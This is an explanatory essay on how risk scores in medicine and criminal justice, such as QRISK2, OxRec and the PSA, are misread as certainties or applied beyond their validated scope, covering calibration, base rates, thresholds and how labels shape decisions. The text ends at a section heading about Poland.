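# Misuse of machine-learning risk scores as certainties or outside their intended scope, and what training can prevent

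## What a risk score is and the two ways it is misused

A risk score is a number or label, computed from data about a person, that estimates the probability of a stated outcome within a stated time. British GPs use a score called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Prison and probation services use scores to estimate the risk of reoffending, and other agencies use them to estimate the risk of fraud or of harm to a child. Officially, a person makes the decision, with the score as one piece of evidence.

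People misuse these scores in two ways. Deterministic use means acting on a score as if it settled what the person is or will do. Out-of-scope use means applying a score to people or decisions other than those its developer built and tested it for. Both can happen with a formula short enough to fit on a card or with a machine-learning model, in which a computer finds the patterns in the data with less guidance from the analyst. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, covers both kinds of model with a single checklist.

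Organisations use scores because unaided judgement is fallible too. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements and found that the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did.

### From past cases to a number

A developer starts with past cases whose outcomes are known. The data for each case include facts about the person at the start, called predictors, and what happened afterwards. The developer picks a type of formula, and a computer adjusts the formula's weights until the estimates fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The finished formula uses a new person's facts to calculate a probability, which is often then converted into a label such as "high risk".

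Suppose a developer wants to estimate the chance of a new conviction within two years of release from prison, using only two facts: whether the person had a conviction before the present one, and whether they are under 25. The fitting yields

z = −2 + 0.8 × (prior conviction) + 0.6 × (under 25)

where each bracket counts 1 for yes and 0 for no. Since z can fall below 0 or rise above 1, the logistic function squeezes it into the range of a probability:

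p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a 22-year-old with a prior conviction, z = −2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −0.6, and p = 1 / (1 + 1.82), or about 35%. For a 40-year-old without one, z = −2 and p is about 12%. A prior conviction multiplies the odds of a new conviction by e^0.8, roughly 2.2, at either age. The calculation includes nothing else about the person, so the 22-year-old gets 35% whether or not he has a job or a place to live.

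Now imagine 1,000 people leaving prison, and suppose that the estimates turn out exactly right, give or take rounding:

| Prior conviction | Under 25 | People | Score | New convictions within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 400 | 12% | 48 |
| No | Yes | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Yes | No | 250 | 23% | 58 |
| Yes | Yes | 150 | 35% | 53 |

Real scores are built the same way, with more predictors. Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, built a tool called OxRec from the records of 47,326 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They linked prison data to national registers of convictions, income and psychiatric diagnoses. They then fitted a Cox regression, which is related to the toy formula but allows for different lengths of follow-up, on 37,100 people and tested it on the other 10,226, who came from different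 parts of the country. The resulting formula has 14 items, including age, previous violent crime and drug use disorder. A free web calculator uses it to estimate the probability of violent reoffending within one and two years. The calculator also labels the two-year risk as low if it is under 10%, medium from 10% to 50%, and high above that.

### Measuring how good a score is

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. In the toy group it is 199 in 1,000, about 20%; for violent reoffending within two years in the Swedish data it was 18%. When the base rate is low, accuracy is a poor measure of a model. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* gives the example of a population where 1% of people will commit a violent crime. A model that predicts that nobody will commit one is right 99% of the time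 but identifies none of the people who will.

A score is calibrated when its predicted frequencies match the actual ones. For example, about 20 in 100 people with a score of 20% should have the outcome. The toy score was built to be calibrated. A score that gave all 1,000 people the base rate of 20% would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for telling them apart.

The AUC measures how well a score tells people apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The toy score has an AUC of about 0.63. OxRec reached 0.76 for two-year violent reoffending in its test group.

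A score can keep a good AUC while its percentages become badly wrong, because the AUC depends only on the order in which the score ranks people. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) make this point about surgery in *Perioperative risk scores*. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery score, across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, but by the end of the period the average predicted death rate was 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed this error, and patients deciding whether to have an operation would have been told a risk nearly three times too high. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends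 checking both the ranking and the percentages, as well as clinical utility, which is whether using the model leads to better decisions on average.

A threshold is the score at which a label or an action changes. In England, the advisory body NICE recommends offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose ten-year cardiovascular risk exceeds 10% if lifestyle changes are not enough. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%, according to advice that Geddes circulated to GP practices in *In full*, a letter from NHS England. A patient with a 15% risk therefore moved above the threshold that year without any change in health.

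A score's validated population is the group on which someone has checked its predictions against real outcomes. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, give the example of T-MACS, a score for diagnosing heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and checked it in others nearby. A London hospital that wanted to adopt it would need to check it on London patients, and an existing study from Australia and New Zealand would not help much. Sperrin and colleagues would therefore stop calling scores "validated" and write only "validated for" a named population and setting. Van Calster and colleagues go further and regard any single validation study as a snapshot, because patients, measurements and medical practice all vary and change.

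### What "intended use" covers

The developer's intended use specifies the outcome, the time span, the group of people, the decision and the user. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report all of these, along with the reasons for any threshold used to assign a label. Their checklist applies only to what goes into a scientific paper, so it doesn't control how a hospital or a court later uses the model.

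OxRec's intended use is fairly clear. It estimates the risk that a person leaving a Swedish prison will be convicted of a new violent crime within one or two years. Any health or criminal justice professional may use it to decide whom to consider for help that does no harm, particularly treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Fazel and colleagues state that its accuracy for individuals is low and that the score does not justify preventive detention. They also rule out using it for forensic psychiatric patients and want new tests before other countries adopt it.

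Even this careful description leaves one boundary unclear. The same paper suggests that the tool could assist decisions about the timing of parole, which also affect how long someone stays locked up. A parole board would have to decide for itself when using the tool for timing becomes preventive detention.

### Two misuses, and a score that is simply wrong

Even if the toy score is perfect for the 1,000 people in the table, an official can misread it. Suppose the official takes 35% to mean that a person will reoffend, and refuses early release to all 150 people in the bottom row. Of those, 97 would have had no new convictions. The share of flagged people who do have the outcome, here about 35%, is called the positive predictive value. If the official instead treats everyone at 12% as safe, 48 of them will still be convicted again, nearly as many as the 53 in the bottom row. Better software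 would not prevent either mistake, because the score is already right.

A person can act on a risk score without using it deterministically. Fazel and colleagues point out that with a 10% threshold for statins, up to 90% of the patients above it will not have the predicted heart attack or stroke within the period the score covers. A GP can still reasonably offer them statins, since the treatment is worth offering at that level of risk and patients can decline. The GP would be using the score deterministically if they treated it as a diagnosis that no other fact about the patient could outweigh. Deterministic use can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, or from a rule that ties a fixed consequence to a label.

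Out-of-scope use can make the same perfect formula give wrong risks even if nobody overrates it. Suppose a second region adopts it where new convictions are so much rarer that the correct starting value would be −3 instead of −2. A young person with a prior conviction there has a risk of about 17%, but the formula still returns 35%. The ranking of the four rows doesn't change, so nothing looks wrong. Statisticians call such a difference between old data and new cases dataset shift.

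A score can also be misused when it is applied to the people it was built for but used to make a different decision. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, cite the "off-label" use of reoffending scores to help set the length of a sentence. The toy score estimates the chance of a conviction after release. It contains no information about whether an extra year in prison would raise or lower that chance, which a judge who wants to prevent crime would need to know.

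Suresh and Guttag classify such cases as "deployment bias", which arises when people use or interpret a system in inappropriate ways. The category also includes treating a score as a certainty, while applying a score to a different population mostly falls under another of their categories. To work out what training can prevent, it seems more useful to divide misuse by whether the user is wrong about how certain the score makes the outcome or about where the score applies.

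Using a risk score outside its intended scope means relying on it without evidence that it works there, although it may turn out to work. Bedford and colleagues describe a British calculator developed to compare hospitals fairly after emergency abdominal surgery. Doctors increasingly use it to estimate a single patient's risk of death. Later studies found that it ranked patients by risk better than an older score made for surgical audit, and international guidelines now recognise it. Doctors who adopted it before those studies appeared could not have known that it would perform well.

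Some scores are wrong even when everyone uses them as intended. In 2016 TPP, the company behind a records system called SystmOne, found that its built-in version of QRISK2 had been misreading patients' records. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that errors in translating one set of medical codes into another meant that scores since 2009 might be too high or too low. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Most errors were small, and the main danger was to patients whose scores had crossed a treatment threshold because of the error. In a more serious case, the Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, reported in February 2026 that a probation algorithm contained swapped formulas (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*,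 2026). The inspectorate calculated that the fault led to a wrong assessment of reoffending risk in about a quarter of recommendations.

Repairing the code fixes errors of this kind but does not prevent either misuse. A GP who fully understood that QRISK2 gives only an estimate would still have read out the wrong estimate. The advice that Geddes circulated covered the fault and both misuses. It reminded GPs to use clinical judgement when interpreting any score, and not to use QRISK2 for certain groups, including people over 85 and people with type 1 diabetes, whom they should treat as high-risk without calculating a score.

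EuroSCORE is hard to categorize. Its formula had no bug, and surgeons kept using it for heart operations as its developers intended, but the patients and the surgery had changed since it was developed. This is probably best classed as out-of-scope use that arose gradually without anyone noticing, so a description of a score's intended use needs to include a date.

### Who can know what

Four parties handle a score, and each can check different things. The developer knows where the data came from and how well the predictions performed in testing, but usually has little control over the decisions that follow. The deploying organisation can compare predictions with outcomes among its own patients or prisoners, which few others can do.

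The user, who reads the score when deciding a case, may know a great deal about the person that never entered the formula. But a user cannot judge calibration from a handful of cases, because a score of 35% is compatible with the person either reoffending or not. The person scored can often tell whether the facts entered into the formula are true, if someone reveals them.

In the QRISK2 case, ClinRisk had developed the score, TPP had built it into SystmOne, and GPs read the results on their screens. A GP who cleared the pre-filled form and typed in the patient's details by hand would have got the right result, but had little reason to do the work twice. Letting patients check their records for mistakes would not have helped either, because the error was in how the software translated those records.

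## What a score says about one person

Nobody can tell from a risk score what a particular person will do, even when the code is correct, the people scored are the ones the developer built the tool for, and the percentages match the outcomes. When the outcome is rare, most of the people the tool marks as high-risk will never have it.

### What a flag is worth

Imagine an agency that screens 2,000 people for an outcome that 5% of them will have. Its tool flags 70% of the people who will have the outcome, and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else:

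| | Will have the outcome | Will not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 285 | 355 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 1,615 | 1,645 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The positive predictive value is 70 out of 355, or about 20%. About four in five flagged people are flagged wrongly, because 15% of the large group without the outcome is more people than 70% of the small group with it.

The flag is still informative: fewer than 2% of the unflagged people have the outcome, and a flagged person is about eleven times as likely to have it. The tool classifies 1,685 of the 2,000 people correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 84% accuracy. But an official who took this to mean that a flagged person has an 84% chance of the outcome would overestimate that chance by a factor of four.

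In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and f the share of other people whom it flags, then

positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Keeping s at 70% and f at 15%, and changing only the base rate, gives very different results for 2,000 people:

| Base rate | Flagged people who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14 of 311 (5%) |
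| 5% | 70 of 355 (20%) |
| 20% | 280 of 520 (54%) |
| 50% | 700 of 850 (82%) |

At a base rate of 5%, the flag would be right more often than wrong only if the developer cut false alarms from 15% of unaffected people to under 4% without missing more true cases.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has to work with a very low base rate. Judges in many parts of the United States see its results when they decide whether to release someone before trial. It uses nine factors to estimate the chances of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence (APPR, *How the PSA Works*). *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), describes the PSA as a simple points system whose weights appear to come from a logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

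For violence, the judge sees a flag that is on or off, not a percentage. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) lists the factors that count towards the flag: a violent current charge (especially at age 20 or younger), a charge already pending, any past conviction, and a past conviction for violence.

In Cook County, which includes Chicago, police rearrested 1% of people with the flag and 0.5% of people without it, according to figures from bail-reform advocate Sharlyn Grace in The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. Flagged people had double the risk of the others, but 99 out of 100 of them had no such arrest, so the flag's positive predictive value was about 1%. The low base rate makes it hard to do much better. In Washington, DC, 88% of defendants go free before trial, and police arrest only 1% of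 them for a violent crime, according to the Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). At that base rate, even the imaginary tool above would be right about only one flagged person in twenty.

The 1% figure may somewhat understate how well the flag predicts. Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020), in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, point out that such studies can count arrests only among released people. If judges detain the flagged defendants who worry them most, the safer ones are left in the data, and the tool looks worse than it is. This bias is unlikely to change the figure much. If judges had detained half of all flagged people in Cook County, the detained half would need a risk of 19%, nineteen times that of the released half, to bring the positive predictive value up to even 10%.

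Greiner and colleagues found moderate evidence that the PSA was valid in McLean County. In studies of this kind, "valid" usually means that people in higher categories fail more often than people in lower ones. If the sample is large enough, a flag can pass that test even when only 1% of flagged people fail, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. A judge who hears that the tool is validated therefore learns that flagged people are riskier than others, but not whether they are dangerous.

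Positive predictive values can be much higher where the outcome is common. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of the 618 offenders in its original data, 192 (31%) committed further violence. A court that flagged everyone in the top three categories would have flagged 112 people, of whom 72 (64%) were violent again. That percentage is far higher than for the PSA's flag, but the court would still have flagged 40 people who were not violent again and missed 120 who were.

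### The dispute over margins of error

The same VRAG data became the centre of a long dispute about whether such a percentage means anything for an individual. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, asked how precise these tools are for one person, given that developers build them from data on groups but courts use them for life-and-death decisions about individuals. They answered that the margins of error for individuals made the results "virtually meaningless". Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, set out the argument in detail to refute it.

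The argument starts from the undisputed premise that a percentage from a small sample is less certain than one from a large sample. In the fifth VRAG category, 41 of 116 offenders (35%) were violent again, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate for the wider group in 95% of samples.) Hart and colleagues then treated an individual as a sample of one. They replaced n = 116 with n = 1 in the formula, and the interval widened to between 3% and 91%. They also complained that the groups' intervals overlapped so much that the nine categories amounted to only three.

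Imrey and Dawid reject changing the sample size in the formula from 116 to 1. The formula estimates the rate in a group from the outcomes of n of its members. When n is 1, it still estimates the group's rate, not the risk of a particular person. One person also either relapses into violence or doesn't, so the observed rate in a sample of one can only be 0% or 100%, not 35%.

They also show that no better formula could do this with these data. Suppose 60% of people in a category reoffend. Everyone in it might have the same 60% chance, or 60% of them might be certain to reoffend and the other 40% certain not to. Under either assumption, for two people drawn at random, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. The two assumptions give the same probabilities for a sample of any size, so records with one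 outcome per person can never show which is true.

To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to observe the same people repeatedly. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures. Researchers have also interviewed 132 mentally ill people every week about violence and other matters. But a court deciding whether to release a man can't release him many times to count how often he offends.

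Earlier critics objected more simply that a person either reoffends or does not, so a range that is 95% certain to contain the actual outcome must include both possibilities whenever the risk is between 5% and 95%. Suppose a test could sort offenders perfectly into people with a 10% risk and people with a 90% risk. A parole board would want such a test, but the range for every person would still include both outcomes. The same is true when a psychologist judges someone "low risk" without a formula, unless "low" means below 5%.

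Imrey and Dawid are right about the statistics. The individual intervals are not even rough estimates of anything, and they should play no part in a court's decision. The complaint about overlapping categories is also weaker than it looks. More data would narrow the group intervals, and Imrey and Dawid could already distinguish five levels of risk instead of three by using the steady upward trend across the categories.

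Imrey and Dawid do accept part of the original worry, which is that nobody can say how far a particular offender's own risk lies from the average for the category. They distinguish an *individualized* risk, which is the rate among people who share certain characteristics, from an *individual* risk, which would belong to one person alone. Risk tools supply only individualized risks. Imrey and Dawid blame much of the confusion on phrases like "her risk", which seem to treat a number that came from other people's records as a property of the woman herself.

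Some software encourages this confusion. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives a typical output from a program called COVR. The output puts the likelihood that a named person will commit a violent act in the next several months between 20% and 32%, with a best estimate of 26%. By Imrey and Dawid's reasoning, that range can describe only people who get the same result, and the named person's own risk, if there is such a thing, might lie well outside it.

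### Which group does the person belong to?

If a person's score is the rate in a group, someone has to choose the group. The 22-year-old with a prior conviction, from the toy example in the previous section, belongs to several. Among all 1,000 people leaving prison, 20% had a new conviction within two years. The rate was 27% among those under 25, 28% among those with a prior conviction, and 35% among those with both characteristics. All four figures are correct, and a developer who also recorded whether he had a job would get a fifth.

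Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Choosing the narrowest group may not solve it. Dawid uses the term "deep" risk for the hypothetical real risk that a person's figure would settle at if enough detail were added, and he doubts that it exists. In his example, the figure is the chance that a man called Sam will die within a year. Each added fact about Sam shrinks the group of people who match him, until only Sam is left and there is no rate to observe. There is also little evidence that the figure would settle before then. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the table, even a coin toss might have a "deep" probability of 0 or 1.

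Calibration doesn't solve the problem. Dawid points out that a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening is calibrated if it rains every other day. In the same way, all four figures for the 22-year-old are calibrated for their own groups. Developers of criminal justice tools often don't report calibration at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies give any measure of it.

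A stricter test would check the forecasts within every subset of days that can be selected using the available information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. The forecaster who always says 50% would fail on the days after rain. Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this stricter test, their forecasts must become practically identical in the long run. So a person can have an essentially correct risk, but only relative to a stated body of information, and different information about the same person could give a different correct risk. Dawid adds that these correct values are typically impossible to compute.

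Group rates can still be useful. Dawid himself thinks the death rate among people like Sam can be extremely helpful to Sam or his insurer. But a user who knows something important that the formula leaves out, such as a recent stroke or a new job, has good reason to think the person belongs to a different group from the one the score is based on.

### Same patient, different model

Different models can give the same person very different scores, even when they use the same facts about that person. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks*, compared 19 models for predicting whether a patient would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. Twelve were machine-learning models and seven were statistical models, including QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2. The study used the records of 3.66 million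 patients at 391 English general practices. All but one of the models used the same predictors as QRISK3, and all had AUCs of about 0.87.

The researchers then looked at patients to whom QRISK3 gave a risk of about 10% (9.5% to 10.5%). Other models gave these patients much lower scores:

| Model | Risk for patients at about 10% on QRISK3 |
|---|---|
| Logistic model | 2.2–5.8% |
| Neural network | 2.4–7.2% |
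| Random forest | 2.9–9.2% |
| Random forest from different software | 3.1–9.3% |

A patient close to the English threshold for statins on one calculator could be far from it on another. Of the 223,815 patients above the study's own threshold of 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below it with another model.

Several of the models were equally accurate only as measured by AUC. Many patients move away or die before the ten years are up, and these models counted them as having stayed free of disease. As a result, they predicted risks well below the actual ones, and some of the models' disagreement with QRISK3 is therefore error. Li and colleagues, who reported the problem, recommend against using such models for long-term risks unless developers fix it.

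But this error can't be the whole explanation. For patients who all had about 10% on QRISK3, the random forest's estimates ranged from 2.9% to 9.2%. If the model had underestimated risk by a fixed proportion, they would all have had about the same lower figure. The scores also varied when the team excluded patients with incomplete records, and when it built the same type of model with different software packages.

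The AUC does not show these differences because it measures only how well a model ranks pairs of people, and most patients have a low risk. Swapping the ranks of two patients with risks of 1% and 1.5% can affect the AUC as much as swapping two at 10% and 20%, though only the second swap is likely to matter for treatment. Dawid's result suggests that models that use the same information and still disagree this much cannot all be calibrated within the smaller groups defined by that information, however good their overall figures are.

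This is more troubling than the dispute over VRAG for someone who has to decide about a patient. A GP who understands that 10% is a group rate may still not know that a different, apparently equally good model would have made it 4%. The screen doesn't show this, and because the developer usually picks the model long before the patient arrives, the GP has no practical way of finding out.

### Showing how uncertain the estimate is

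Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that developers should report the uncertainty around every estimate. Their main concern is instability, meaning how much a person's score would differ if the developer had collected a different sample of patients of the same size.

A developer can use a technique called bootstrapping to estimate how much one person's score depends on which patients were used to build the model. The developer draws a new sample at random from the original patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and rebuilds the model from scratch. After repeating this thousands of times, the developer can see how widely the models' estimates for that person vary.

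Riley and colleagues built two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and another from a random 500 of them, and applied both to the same five people. The small model gave one person a risk of 24%, but its 95% uncertainty interval ran from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know that the model could barely distinguish a fairly low risk from a very high one. A brain-injury calculator called CRASH already shows an interval with its estimate. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 48% to 69%, so the risk is high even at the lower end.

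These intervals, unlike those Hart and colleagues wanted, describe uncertainty about the rate among people with the same recorded characteristics, so they shrink as the developer adds data. They also omit some sources of error. Rebuilding one type of model thousands of times does not show what another type would have predicted, so even when the interval is narrow, different types of model may disagree in the way Li and colleagues found. The interval may also be misleading if the original patients were unlike the person in the clinic.

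Regulators, as well as the doctor, can use the intervals, for example to reject a model built from too few patients. The intervals can also show that a model is less reliable for some groups, which a single percentage would not. Riley and colleagues cite a model of emergency care during chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

It is less clear whether doctors should tell patients about this uncertainty. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's figure of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. The family might have chosen different treatment had they known how uncertain it was. Other patients may find a range confusing or frightening, particularly since "70 out of 100 people like you" already leaves them unsure whether they will be among the 70. Riley and colleagues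 conclude that the uncertainty should always be available, but that doctors should not present it to every patient by default. That seems right for a consultation, where the patient can ask questions. Withholding it from a judge is harder to defend, because the judge may be about to detain someone who cannot decline.

### When a weak prediction is enough

It can be reasonable to act on a flag even when it isn't right about most of the people it marks. Imrey and Dawid ask the reader to imagine a 50% chance that someone will attempt murder within the next week. The attempt would be as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the authorities would surely consider protecting the intended victim.

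Lower probabilities can justify action too, if the action does little harm. Suppose the agency with 355 flagged people offers each of them a visit from a support worker. For every person who was heading for the outcome, about four others get a visit they did not need. If the visits work and people can refuse them, that is probably a good use of the flag. With the same positive predictive value of 20%, locking up all 355 would detain 285 people who would never have had the outcome.

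People decide for themselves how much risk justifies a medical procedure. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. At exactly 5%, he accepts that about 19 out of 20 men with the same risk would have a biopsy without having cancer. An older man with several other illnesses might reasonably refuse a biopsy at that risk.

Refusing to use imperfect predictions can also cause harm. A letter printed with *Authors' reply* objected that avoiding these tools would make decisions less accurate, which would harm victims, restrict offenders needlessly, or both. This is a fair objection to returning to unaided judgement, since the tools tend to predict better, but it does not show that a particular score is good enough to justify a particular restriction.

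In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, officials removed wording that made the PSA's results look like advice to detain people. The county combines the scores for missed court dates and new arrests in a table of recommendations. The highest-risk cells used to read "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions", and 3,979 of the 22,387 cases that Severson and Ferguson studied fell into them. In April 2023, officials relabelled those cells with the name of the strictest level of supervision, without changing how the county supervised anyone. They explained that the tool was meant to help set conditions for people whom a judge had already decided to release.

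## How a probability becomes a label and then a rule

Officials in Bernalillo County renamed the highest-risk cells in their table without changing the underlying scores. Many organisations similarly divide the range of probabilities into a few named bands, then decide what staff should do with the people in each band. Both steps are choices that cannot be made from the statistics alone.

### Where a cut-off comes from

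Where to put a threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Suppose a probation agency can either supervise a person closely or leave them alone. Supervising someone who would not have reoffended is a false alarm, and leaving alone someone who does reoffend is a miss. For a person with probability p, supervision has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Supervision is the better choice when

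(1 − p) × cost of false alarm < p × cost of miss

Solving for p gives the threshold t above which the agency should act:

t = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 3, so the threshold is t = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%. Among the 1,000 people in the toy example, the agency would supervise only the 150 with a score of 35%. It would make 97 false alarms and 146 misses, for a weighted total of 97 + 3 × 146 = 535. The total would rise to 553 if the agency also supervised the 250 people at 23%, and to 597 if it supervised nobody.

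An agency that considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm gets a threshold of about 17% and supervises 600 people. It uses the same formula on the same population as the first agency but labels four times as many people "high risk".

The calculation assumes that supervision always works. If it prevents only half of new offences, the benefit of catching a future offender falls from 3 to 1.5, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%, which nobody in the toy group would meet. The calculation also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although close supervision may lead one person to lose a job and barely affect another.

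Someone also has to weigh the harm a false alarm does to the supervised person against the harm a miss does to a future victim. Data can help estimate the size of each harm, but how much weight each one gets is a policy choice. Once the agency prints "high risk" on a file, the reader can't see that anyone made that choice.

If a score is calibrated and the action works, an organisation that acts at a threshold t behaves as if a miss were (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 50%, the two mistakes count as equally bad. At 20% a miss counts as four times as bad as a false alarm, and at 10% nine times. The people who set the threshold may never have calculated this ratio, and they may have had other reasons for their choice, such as a limited budget.

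### Three meanings of "high risk" in one office

Dutch probation staff work with several definitions of "high risk" at once. For most people they use a Dutch version of OxRec, the reoffending tool built on Swedish prison records. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences they also use Static-99R, a points system with ten items, such as age, earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger. The Dutch justice inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives the cut-offs, from which the last column follows:

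| Tool and predicted outcome | "High" starts at | Implied cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OxRec, any new offence | 50% | 1.0 |
| OxRec, new violent offence | 30% | 2.3 |
| Static-99R, new sexual offence | 19.6% | 4.1 |

A 20% risk is therefore "high" on Static-99R, "medium" for violence on OxRec, and "low" for offending in general on OxRec.

Different cut-offs can be reasonable. The tools predict different outcomes, often over different periods. OxRec covers one or two years, while evaluators commonly report Static-99R results over five. A sexual assault also does far more harm than a shoplifting offence, so it makes sense to act on a lower probability of sexual assault. But staff cannot see that the cut-offs differ, because Static-99R shows them the points for each item and a label, but no percentage. The inspectorate warns that they may misinterpret the categories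 as a result. It also found that nobody had checked the calibration of Static-99R in the Netherlands, so it is unclear whether a score of six points deserves the label "high" there.

Even a single tool's risk labels can change when it is used elsewhere. A 40% risk of violent reoffending is "medium" on the original OxRec calculator, where "high" starts above 50%, but it is "high" in a Dutch probation report.

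The percentage may not reach the person who decides, even when a report prints it next to the label. Dutch probation reports give both for OxRec. The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that referred to OxRec's estimates. They described the risk category, and only a few also gave the percentage. Judges may have read the percentages without writing them down, but a lawyer or a later court that relies on the ruling usually has only the category.

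### How people read labels and numbers

Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Same Score, Different Message*, tested how much the wording of a risk result matters. They asked people who had reported for jury duty to judge a sexual offender from his Static-99R result. Each person read about either a high or a low score, presented as a category such as "high", a comparison with other sexual offenders, or the percentage of similar offenders who had reoffended.

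According to a summary of the experiment, *Juror ratings of risk appear dependent upon communication format in Static-99R reports*, participants rated the high scorer as more dangerous than the low scorer when they saw a category, but not when they saw either of the statistical formats. The high scorer also seemed notably more dangerous with the label than without it. People who read about a low score tended to call the result unimportant and hard to understand, so the tool was more persuasive when it indicated high risk.

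Another mock-jury experiment used four levels of Static-99R risk and asked whether the man should be committed, meaning detained because of what he might do. Higher risk led to more votes for commitment only when the jurors saw labels. The jurors also did not distinguish well between the four levels, and seemed to sort them into just "low" and "high". Readers may therefore ignore intermediate categories that a developer adds to make a label less crude.

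The reader matters as well as the format. *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, an adaptation of the experiment by Varela and colleagues, found that perceptions of risk depended on the risk level and the reader's personality.

Numbers convey probabilities more accurately than words alone. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, studied the official schemes that some organisations use to fix the meaning of words such as "likely". In an experiment with 1,202 people, they presented probabilities in words, in numbers, or in both. Participants' interpretations agreed better with the scheme when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Seeing numbers also helped them distinguish between low and high probabilities.

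These results can be reconciled because Mandel and Irwin measured whether people understood which probability the sender meant, while Varela and colleagues measured how dangerous a man seemed. A juror can understand that 20% of similar men reoffended without knowing whether 20% is a lot. Whoever set the cut-off for "high" has already decided that. A juror who is given the label then adopts that person's judgement about acceptable risk, while believing that it is a finding about the man.

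Nicholas Scurich argues in *The case against categorical risk estimates* (2018) that evaluators should stop using risk categories, partly because there is no consensus on what level of risk "high" means. He acknowledges that judges and practitioners prefer the categories and that the manuals of widely used tools require them. One reason for the preference is that, as *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* points out, lay people appear to have difficulty with percentages, frequencies and likelihood ratios.

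Dropping labels would probably leave many readers unable to use the score. A better report would give the percentage, the outcome and period it refers to, the cut-off, and who chose the cut-off. The experiments above don't show whether judges would respond like jurors. Judges read many such reports, so they may have learned what the categories mean, or may only have become used to them.

### How advice hardens

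Staff are usually formally allowed to reject a label, but whether they do depends a good deal on how the organisation arranges the work.

Dutch probation staff must fill in OxRec for every suspect or offender they report on. The software automatically copies the percentage and the label into the report. It displays the result just before staff enter their own final judgement, and the inspectorate thinks this order may steer them towards the tool's result. Staff may depart from it, but they have to give reasons.

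When an employee departs from a risk score, a written explanation lets a supervisor or a court check whether the departure makes sense. But if only departures need an explanation, disagreeing with the score takes more work than agreeing and leaves a record with the employee's name on it. Requiring a short reason either way would remove much of that difference.

The final judgement of Dutch staff matched OxRec in 78% of cases and the sexual offending tools in 82.1%. Staff and tools consider much of the same information, so high agreement does not prove that the tools decided these cases. The inspectorate notes that nobody can tell from the OxRec figures what staff would have concluded without the tool. A low override rate is more worrying when there is separate evidence that staff lacked the time or freedom to disagree, as there was in Poland.

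### Poland: profiles cut to fit a budget

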